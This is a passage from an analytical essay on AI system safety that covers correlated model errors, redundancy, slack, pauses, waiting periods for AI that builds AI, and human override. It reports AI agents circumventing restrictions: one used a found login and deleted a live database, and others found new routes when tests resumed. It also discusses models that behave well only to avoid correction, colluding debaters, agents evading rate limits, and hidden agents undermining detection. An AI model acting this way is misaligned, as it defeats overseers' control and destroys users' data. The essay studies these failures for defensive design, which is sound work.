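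Most of the students had little professional experience, and one problem cannot represent all software. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment so strongly that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But Knight and Leveson's explanation of the result, that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, is plausible. When a questionnaire asked the students which parts had troubled them most, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

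Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates the most critical systems require. Checking that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours takes about as much testing as checking that a single program fails that rarely.

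Diverse versions can still be useful. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two programs control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects itself, and the crew can fly and land safely without it. On the railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, signals turn red when two programs disagree. Neither system has to determine which program is right, because each can switch to a safe state. But comparing outputs offers no protection when both programs make the same mistake.

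### One power room in Manhattan

Hardware can also have a high β. In 1991 all the main and backup telephone lines for air traffic control around New York ran through equipment powered from one room on the 20th floor of 33 Thomas Street, an AT&T building in Manhattan. Horn (2026) reconstructs the outage in *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control*. On 17 September the electricity company asked AT&T to run the building on its own generators for the day. The changeover at 10:10 am caused a voltage spike, which tripped a badly adjusted relay and knocked out the rectifiers that supplied the room's direct current, so batteries took over.

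The batteries could have given staff more than six hours to reset the relay, but they also kept every line working, which hid the fault. An indicator bulb had burned out. A second alarm was missing a metal strap, and nobody had checked it for 15 months. A bell rang, but someone had clamped it and it was too quiet to hear. At 4:40 p.m. the batteries ran flat, and controllers at the regional radar centre and the towers of three airports lost their radar feeds, main radios and data links at the same moment. GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993) reports 1,174 cancelled or delayed flights and 85,000 inconvenienced passengers. Full service took more than seven hours to return.

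The main and backup telephone routes could all fail together because they relied on the same power supply, which a diagram of the lines alone would not have shown. PocketOS had the same problem because its ordinary backups were stored on the same volume as its data.

The alarm with the missing strap also had a design flaw. Its wire carried current only during a fault, so a broken wire looked the same as a healthy power plant. If the wire had carried current all the time and the alarm had sounded whenever the current stopped, it would have revealed the missing strap at once.

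### Different models, same mistakes

Dietterich's advice to use diverse models assumes that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption using the answers of 349 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models to another. In the second set, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

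Random choice is still a useful comparison even though some wrong options are more tempting than others, because a tempting wrong answer is the kind of shared cause that makes a second opinion worthless.

Models also judge similar models more leniently. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51 per cent. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, second opinions will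 become less useful while people come to depend on them more.

The models in both studies are now old, but newer results point the same way. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 per cent), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those. A standard statistical model, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, had predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1 per cent.

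The models were more likely to all fail the same question when they had no answer options to choose from. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. When dozens of models choose among a few options, one will often be right by luck. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a group of models look more diverse than it is, and most real work does not come with answer options.

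Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a figure on the loss. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and φ was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no panel of any size can be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. Kohli's standard of correctness was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

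### Whether safety methods fail together

A developer can also combine several safety methods in the hope that one catches what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this depends heavily on whether the methods fail for the same reasons. Ten methods that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but a tenth of the time if they shared every cause. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods, which aim to make a model behave as people intend, against seven general causes of failure.

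In Dung and Mai's analysis, the three methods that are easiest to add to current training have nearly the same weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another on ratings from an AI model, and the third trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor. All three may fail if a model behaves well in training only to avoid correction, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Training on people's ratings may also fail once a model's abilities far exceed those of its raters, and the other two may fail if abilities jump suddenly between model generations.

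Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the two collude. Representation engineering finds and adjusts a model's internal patterns associated with traits such as honesty. Collusion does not affect it, but early deception might. Using both would cover almost everything on Dung and Mai's list. The main gap is that training may carry over badly to situations unlike the training data, a weakness they find in six of the seven methods.

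Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than measured failures. They also left out monitoring and deployment controls, which could fail for different reasons than training does. Their table is better evidence that the standard methods back one another up poorly than that any particular combination would work.

### Where voting works

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) argue for redundancy in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They work for Lyzr, a company with a commercial interest in AI agents. Their method splits a job into steps small enough to have one checkable answer, such as extracting a figure from a financial document, and takes the majority answer from several models at each step. They calculate that if each of five agents is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time.

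That calculation assumes the agents' errors are independent. If the agents shared a tenth of their errors, the majority would be wrong about 0.6 per cent of the time, which is five times the calculated rate but still less than an eighth of a single agent's.

Patel and colleagues also cite experiments with real models. In one, three models criticised one another until they agreed, and accuracy on hard science questions rose from 46.9 to 68.2 per cent. In another, taking the most common of several answers from one model raised accuracy on school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. Today's models are far better at both tasks, but the reason for the gain still applies. A calculation can go wrong in many ways but has only one right answer, so separate attempts are more likely to agree on that answer than on any particular wrong one.

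Wrong answers do not always scatter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote did worse than the best single model. Kohli's panels did no better:

| Task | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best single model |
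|---|---|---|
| Kohli: does one sentence follow from another? (first data set) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli: the same task, second data set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli: which explanation fits better? | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

These comparisons are slightly biased against voting because they pick the best model after seeing the results. A company that doesn't know which model is best for its task may still want a vote, to protect itself from choosing a bad one. But the voters should be about equally good. When Chen formed groups of three models of unequal ability, weaker models often outvoted the strongest one. When the models were of similar quality, three different ones scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher than three attempts by the best single model.

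*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) explains why repeated attempts help only up to a point. It tested models on rough numerical estimates, like guessing how many piano tuners work in a city. One model's repeated attempts scattered almost independently around its average, and more attempts cancel out that scatter. But different models' averages tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 after allowing for extreme values. In one test, pooling 15 models did not reduce this shared error. Patel and colleagues justify their assumption of independence by noting that each attempt uses a different random seed, which accounts for the scatter but not the shared error.

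### When a backup makes things worse

Perrow and Sagan made the stronger objection that redundancy can itself cause accidents. In their view, a backup adds parts that can interact in new ways, hides the failure of whatever it replaces, and encourages people to take more risks.

A spare needs equipment to detect the failure and switch over, and that equipment can fail too. In the example with β at 0.1, a second channel cuts the chance of total failure from 0.01 to about 0.0011. The system becomes more dangerous only if the probability that the extra equipment causes an accident is above about 0.009. That can happen. At 33 Thomas Street, the switch to backup generators set off the outage, and at Thule, the bomber that crashed was there as a backup for the radar. But a backup is still worth having when the added equipment is simple and much more reliable than the channels it connects.

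Hidden faults are the more serious problem because they disable backups that look reliable in the design. Suppose a backup breaks once every 100 months on average, with no visible sign. If staff test and repair it every month, it is out of order about 0.5 per cent of the time. If they leave it untested for 15 months, as AT&T did with its alarm, it is out of order about 7 per cent of the time.

A reviewer model can hide faults in the same way. Suppose it catches nine mistakes in ten, and an update raises the error rate of the agent it reviews from 1 to 5 per cent. The error rate users see rises only from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, which a team could easily dismiss as chance. The team would notice the change much sooner if it counted the reviewer's corrections.

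The claim about risk-taking is harder to test. A manager might give an agent wider permissions because a second model is watching it, or an engineer might skim code that a model has already approved. Either could cancel the benefit of the check. Experiments on groups of models cannot detect this effect, because no one in them acts differently when there is a backup.

A reviewer model also reads text that the agent wrote, so the agent's mistakes can spread to it. Every team in Xie and colleagues' experiments had a reviewer, but the planted error usually spread anyway. Perrow and Sagan's objection is much weaker against a backup, such as a copy of a database in another building, that sits idle until needed, shares little with the main system and is tested regularly.

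The argument against redundancy is also weaker for a checker that can block commands but not issue them. But such checkers can block too many harmless commands. If five independent reviewers each wrongly block 5 per cent of them, together they block about 23 per cent, and staff may begin to override the reviewers by habit.

### Which kinds of diversity help

Using models from different developers is the easiest kind of diversity to arrange, but its benefit so far is small. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how 15 open models judged whether claims were true, reading the judgments from the models' internal values. In one comparison, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a pair still accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims when they came from different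 families, compared with 9.8 per cent when they came from the same one. Another method of reading the internal values showed no benefit at all, so looking inside a model does not guarantee an independent view either.

Their formula helps to explain why the benefit was so small. If two models have the same error rate p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

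These models made many mistakes, so a large part of their joint errors (the p² term) was coincidence. At an error rate of 1 per cent, correlation would account for more than nine-tenths of joint errors, and lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove about a quarter of them. Diversity could therefore help more in very reliable systems than this experiment suggests, provided the correlations are similar when errors are rare.

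Several versions of one developer's model add little redundancy. *Hidden Clones* (2026), on models that handle both images and text, shows that when a large family of models makes almost fully correlated errors, its many votes are worth about one. Counting votes within each family first, and then between families, can keep a large family from getting too much weight, if each family is usually right.

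Differences in method look more promising. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by compressing pairs of their replies to the same chat prompts. Replies that share many patterns compress well together. Models that differed more on this measure shared fewer mistakes on unrelated tests. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. This is a real gain from a test that takes few resources, but it is far smaller than the hundredfold gain that seems to follow from independent errors.

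Different training data should also help, but these studies did not isolate its effect. A company can more easily give its checker different information at the time of use. For example, a checker that reads the database's reply directly can catch a mistake that the agent's summary leaves out. The study of Colombian law similarly concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding (tying answers to source texts), not from consensus.

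Checks that use no AI, such as a compiler, a set of tests or a rule that rejects payments above a limit, differ most from a language model because they have none of its learned habits. But people can write the wrong test or rule, and if a language model writes both a program and its tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. Shared mistakes matter more now that AI has made programs cheap to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program again. If one model writes every version, the versions may have much more in common than the students' programs did.

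Whatever mixture of checks a developer chooses, they need to measure how often all the checks fail on the same case. Chen proves that for three or more models, this rate cannot be calculated from the correlations between pairs. If 3,000 representative cases produce no joint failure, the 3/n rule supports an upper bound of 1 in 1,000. This test requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around that. They ask each of two models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. The method misses any case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

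For small tasks with checkable answers, redundancy can make failures much rarer with modest extra resources. In open-ended work, where it is hard to write a test for the right answer, the practical checkers are mostly other models with many of the same blind spots, so premise 5 still holds even with redundancy.

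## Decoupling, slack and limits on damage

If PocketOS's agent had deleted the storage volume through Railway's website, the company would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The model would have made the same bad guess, and nobody would have understood it any better, but PocketOS would probably have lost a few minutes instead of 30 hours.

Loosening a system's coupling moves it from the cell of Perrow's grid that contains nuclear plants to the one that contains universities. Its parts still interact in unexpected ways, but staff have time to notice and correct a surprise before it does serious harm. Engineers can add this slack to an AI system without understanding the model inside it.

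The extra time helps only if somebody notices the problem. OpenAI's agents were active for eleven days before the company began to stop the tests, so another week of slack might have changed nothing.

### What engineers can loosen

Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that failures of AI agents are especially risky because people have fewer chances to intervene. Engineers can restore some of those chances, or limit what a failure can reach, in at least seven ways:

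| Measure | Link it cuts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, expiring permissions | From an agent's mistake to systems outside its task | Staff must grant access for each job, and the agent stops when it lacks access |
| Reversible actions | From a wrong command to a permanent loss | Storage for old versions; data that should be gone stays longer |
| Delays before irreversible actions | From a command to its effect | Any work that depends on the action has to wait |
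| Rate limits | From one mistake to thousands of repetitions | Correct bulk work slows down too |
| Staged release | From a faulty update to every user | Most users wait longer for improvements and repairs |
| Separate environments | From a test to live systems | Duplicate equipment and less realistic tests |
| Variety among deployed models | From one model's fault to every service | More contracts and testing; some services use a weaker model |

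Several of these ideas are much older than AI agents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take narrow permissions from cybersecurity, where "least privilege" means giving each user only the access a task needs. They take reversible actions from research on how people use computers.

Expiry dates make narrow permissions more useful against an agent that looks for ways around its restrictions. If the login that PocketOS's agent found had expired when staff finished the job they created it for, the agent could not have used it.

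Rate limits reduce damage because the number of wrong actions is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the time it takes to notice and stop it. An agent that wrongly deletes 50 records a second for ten minutes destroys 30,000, while a limit of one a second would reduce that to 600. But a rate limit doesn't help when a single action does all the damage, as at PocketOS. Delaying deletions works better there, provided someone learns of the pending deletion before it takes effect.

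Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. A company can restore a deleted file from an old version, but it cannot recall stolen data or make a customer forget a private message. It can only delay such actions or bar the agent from performing them.

Staged release is better at catching common faults than rare ones. Suppose a company handles a million tasks a day and gives a new model 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, on the first day. A fault that affects one task in 1,000 will almost certainly show up that day. A fault that affects one in a million has a 1 per cent chance of appearing, which rises to 63 per cent after 100 days if the model's share stays the same. Some faults appear only under particular conditions. The defect behind Microsoft's November outage did no harm for over three months, so a trial of a few weeks would probably have missed it.

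Variety among models limits how far one fault can spread. Narayanan and Kapoor compare reliance on a single model to the widespread use of Microsoft Windows that let computer worms spread widely in the 2000s. If each of four suppliers served a quarter of a country's hospitals, one supplier's bad update would reach only that quarter. But four suppliers would issue more updates that could go wrong. Variety also gives less protection against questions that every model gets wrong, because different models share many blind spots.

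### The Flash Crash

Financial markets provide a well-documented test of slack between fast automated systems. On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down about 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the two US market regulators, reconstructed what happened, and their findings are on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

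At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. Its designers had treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

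High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, mostly to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume without bringing in lasting buyers, and the selling program responded by selling faster.

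Under the 9 per cent rule, this loop would run away if each contract sold changed hands more than about 11 times in the next minute. A contract that changes hands m times adds m to the volume, so the program sells 0.09 × m more contracts. When m is above about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, which means the loop gain is above one. In reality other traders also affected the volume, but the rule put no upper limit on the selling speed. The sale took about 20 minutes, although the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

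By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. At that moment a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which ran the E-mini market, automatically stopped trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

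The selling program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising, so removing the original seller cannot explain the recovery. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, which gave buyers time to return.

The pause may not have caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned at those low prices anyway. Pauses have had mixed results elsewhere. On the London Stock Exchange, suspending trading in one share may do little for that share but helps stop trouble from spreading to others. In Japan, pauses are least effective for very volatile shares during a broad fall, which is probably when investors most need them.

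### Would a pause work for AI?

The E-mini pause had several advantages that an AI deployment may lack. The most basic is that the market could safely stop for five seconds. A company can likewise pause a coding agent with little harm, but pausing software that controls a patient's drugs or balances a power grid could itself cause an accident.

One exchange also had the power to stop the whole E-mini market. A company can likewise stop a team of agents that it runs alone, but if its agent deals with other companies' agents, stopping its own may leave the rest of the loop running.

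The trigger was also easy to measure, since a price that falls too far in a few seconds is a clear warning. A company can set similar limits on an agent's deletions or payments, but many dangerous errors would not trip them. An agent that has mistaken a live database for a test copy may work at its usual speed, as may an agent looking for a way around a safeguard.

The pause also helped because the buyers who returned had their own views of what the contracts were worth. Nothing equivalent happens when an agent is paused. If it restarts with the same goal and record of earlier steps, it may well continue where it left off. OpenAI's agents soon found new routes when their tests resumed in July. Pausing an agent therefore has to include some correction, such as clearing its history, changing its task or removing its access.

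The length of the pause matters for the same reason. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program but barely enough for a person to read an alert. An AI system may need to pause for minutes or hours if an engineer has to make the correction.

### Why slack disappears

Slack takes time and resources, so an organisation that keeps it may lose to a rival that doesn't. Maas argued that a race to adopt a technology creates strong pressure to cut back on safety and deploy systems with little testing, even among organisations that have promised to be careful. A defender that waits an hour before each response to a cyberattack may lose the systems it is protecting.

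Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are an old problem and that regulation has ended many of them. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners all once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore much of the harm. The races stopped once governments made the companies pay for their own accidents. Waymo, the more cautious self-driving car company, did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks and eventually left the business. But this example covers only three companies, and accidents on public roads are easy to trace to the company that made the car. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis also excludes military AI, where Maas's argument is strongest.

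The Flash Crash led to a rule that added slack to stock trading. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any individual stock whose price moves by 10 per cent within five minutes. The halt applies on every US stock market, so no exchange loses business to a rival by stopping. A common rule requiring delays for AI agents could similarly keep companies from losing business to faster rivals, at least among companies subject to the same regulator.

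People also restore links that engineers have removed, sometimes for convenience. A team that asks for temporary access every morning will eventually ask for permanent access, which is a form of practical drift. Expiring permissions limit this drift better than written rules do, because access ends unless someone renews it.

Emergencies are harder because removing the slack may be the right decision. When attackers are about to exploit a flaw, a company has good reason to skip staged release and send the repair to every machine at once, but then any mistake in the repair reaches every machine too. The company could decide in advance which machines will always wait an hour, so that a bad repair cannot disable everything.

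### When the safeguard joins the accident

The objection that Perrow and Sagan made to backups applies to other precautions too. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. Maas warned that automatic fail-safes and tripwires in AI systems can also make it harder to find which part has gone wrong.

In the Flash Crash, pauses played a part in both the damage and the recovery. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm's precaution was sensible, but many firms stopped at about the same time, which removed buyers from the market for individual shares just as many others wanted to sell. Some sales then went through at placeholder prices as low as a cent, which market-makers had posted only because the rules required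 them to quote some price. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few moments earlier.

The exchanges later cancelled those trades, which reversed much of the damage they had failed to prevent. Being able to reverse damage is the fourth sense of "designed out".

Safeguards on AI agents could combine in similar ways. An agent's login might expire halfway through a database move, leaving half the records in each place. An agent that hits a rate limit might split its work among several copies of itself, each staying under the limit. If a system holds deletions for 48 hours, engineers may come to rely on that delay, then discover during a fault that the deletions have already gone through.

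Delaying corrections can make a stabilizing feedback loop unstable. Engineers should therefore delay actions that are hard to undo, but not those that restore a safe state. For example, a bank might hold large transfers by an AI agent for a day but let staff block a transfer immediately.

These problems are a reason to choose simple safeguards and rehearse them together. They are a weaker argument against removing connections, because cutting off an agent's access to the payment system reduces the ways the two can interact, while adding three monitors to an agent with full access increases them. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, has worked with exchanges for over a decade on controls for volatile markets, including ones that interrupt runaway loops such as the Flash Crash. Finding the right settings has taken years of adjustment, even though prices are clear and each market has a single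 operator.

### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

The largest proposed use of slack concerns AI that helps to build its successor. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that companies already use models for routine parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data. In the most extreme case he described, a model would build its successor with no human involvement, and that successor would build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal waiting period to keep developers away from that extreme. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

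Amodei compared the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed" of the loop. The wait would prevent a new model from being used immediately to build the next one, and give evaluators time to find faults before the new model could pass them on. With a 60-day wait, a developer that used each new model to build the next could complete at most about six generations a year, however fast the models worked.

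Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Amodei said that the delay had let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presents the choice of 14 days as a sign of pressure from investors to keep pace with rivals. The 14-day version illustrates Maas's objection because it is less than a quarter of the minimum that Anthropic's own chief executive recommends for everyone.

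Critics mostly accept the mechanism but argue that its effect is small. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

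Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of W days, the old model helps researchers do work that would have taken W/s days with the new one. The wait therefore costs them only

W × (1 − 1/s)

days. If s is 1.2, a 60-day wait costs 10 days, and if s is 2 it costs 30. The wait thus slows progress most when a new model is a large improvement, which is when a brake is most useful. But a developer could weaken it by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable".

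In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. On that assumption, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continued. These estimates are very uncertain. They also come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement with Gould and Bostock's results is not independent support.

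Amodei argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, the proposed wait adds a few months. Lifland supports it as a first step but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Häggström (2026) is blunter about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. If six more generations remained, waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks.

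Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would deny people great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The disagreement is partly about what the time would be used for. The proposed wait is long enough to be valuable if evaluators can find and fix a new model's serious faults within two or three months. But if nobody yet knows how to find them, a short wait only postpones the same risk, and a much longer one would have to apply to China as well.

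### Resilience and its limits

All of this assumes that someone can identify the right link to cut. Resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor adopt a definition of as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", prepares for failures that get through anyway. They argue that nobody can identify most of AI's risks before people use it, so a policy that depends on predicting them will be fragile. They recommend that society instead prepare to limit the damage and recover, whatever goes wrong.

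Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for software developers who use AI to defend their programs. These would help against both ordinary accidents and a far more powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting advanced models to a few companies, because a leaked model or a failed safety method could then make the whole defence fail at once. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, calling resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and saying it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that slower changes in people and organisations will determine its effects.

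This approach fits Perrow's theory well. If designers cannot foresee which combination of failures will get past their safeguards, it makes sense to put some effort into surviving it, as Railway did with its off-site copies.

The main objection is that society can recover from a failure only if it is small enough. Suppose one serious AI failure in 50 is too large for society to absorb. After 35 serious failures, the chance that at least one was too large is about even, however well people handled the others. Maas warned that there may be few warning shots, and that a system's past performance may not prepare anyone for the size of its eventual failure. Resilience also depends on noticing the harm. In Cotra's scenario, hidden agents weaken the systems that should detect them, so the people who would organise the recovery do not know that it is needed.

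Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a single AI agent controlling almost every consumer device might destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and argue that this is a reason to prevent such concentration. They also admit that some of their measures, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue those measures cautiously and change course if AI developed differently than they expect. That plan needs some slack, because nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it.

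Resilience therefore works best when something other than the AI limits the largest possible loss, as when a hospital can return to paper records or a power grid can split into separate regions. For an ordinary company, narrow permissions, tested backups and a short delay before deletions cost little compared with the benefit of using agents. People can then both limit the damage and recover from it, so premise 5 fails there on both counts. The premise is much stronger for rival military systems and for AI that builds AI, where one side's slack may give the other an advantage and nobody has shown how large a failure could be.

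## Human override: what it takes for a person to stop a failure

A 48-hour hold on deletions is useful only if somebody cancels the wrong ones. Most plans for running AI safely therefore include a person who can stop the system. Companies arrange this in three main ways:

- Approving each action. The agent proposes a command and waits until a person allows it. Engineers call this keeping a human "in the loop".
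- Supervising with the power to stop. The agent acts without waiting, while a person "on the loop" watches and can interrupt it.
- Shutting down afterwards. Nobody follows the work closely, but someone can cut the agent off once damage appears.

In practice people mix these methods and add others. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers also set limits in advance and plan the work with the agent.

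### Four conditions and a deadline

To stop a failure, a person has to notice it, understand it well enough to choose a response, act in time, and give a command that takes effect. Override fails if any one of these conditions is missing. The time condition is an inequality:

detection time + diagnosis time + action time < time to irreversible harm

Suppose an agent deletes a live database in nine seconds, as happened at PocketOS. A supervisor who notices the command after three seconds, takes ten to work out that it affects live data and two to press a stop button is six seconds too late. More attentive staff would hardly help, but making the agent wait for approval would, because the deletion could not start until someone agreed. A good backup would also help, because the data can be restored as long as the backup survives.

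Suppose a bank's lending model gradually rejects more sound applicants from one district. The bank gets 1,000 applications a month from there and normally approves 60 per cent, but the approval rate starts to fall by half a percentage point a month. Chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by about 1.5 points. If the bank investigates only when the fall is more than twice that size, it will wait seven months and wrongly refuse about 140 people. Diagnosis will be slow too, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Switching back to an older model might take an hour, so an instant stop button would shorten the seven-month failure by only about an hour.

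### Noticing

Operators of automated factories faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm breaks, which nobody did for 15 months at 33 Thomas Street. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

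Bainbridge also warned that automatic controls can hide a developing failure by correcting for it until they no longer can. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

An experiment with a coding agent supports her advice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes defective. Participants readily found defects that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some of those who missed defects had run only general checks, and others had found evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews, one regular user of AI described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked.

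Monitoring software can direct people's attention to suspicious steps, but in December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models are getting harder to oversee (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### Understanding

Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no such time, must decide with very little information, and is out of practice. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running plants manually, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills. She thought the most reliable automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step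 in.

Patriot crews had full authority over firing when they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but in practice the machine was making the decision. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, the crews trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar in both cases. Army investigators found that automation bias, the tendency to surrender one's own judgement to a machine, had contributed. This bias was widespread among Patriot units, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

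People can also trust machines too little, so telling supervisors to trust them less is not a full remedy. In forecasting experiments, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made mistakes, and they preferred the human even after seeing the algorithm do better. A supervisor needs to know when a system is likely to be wrong, which takes practice with realistic failures. Patriot crews, for example, now train on scenarios like those of 2003.

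AI agents' approval prompts often leave out the information a person needs to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of 290 problem reports. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, an instruction to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the agent acted without any approval prompt, in some cases because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

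### When approval becomes a habit

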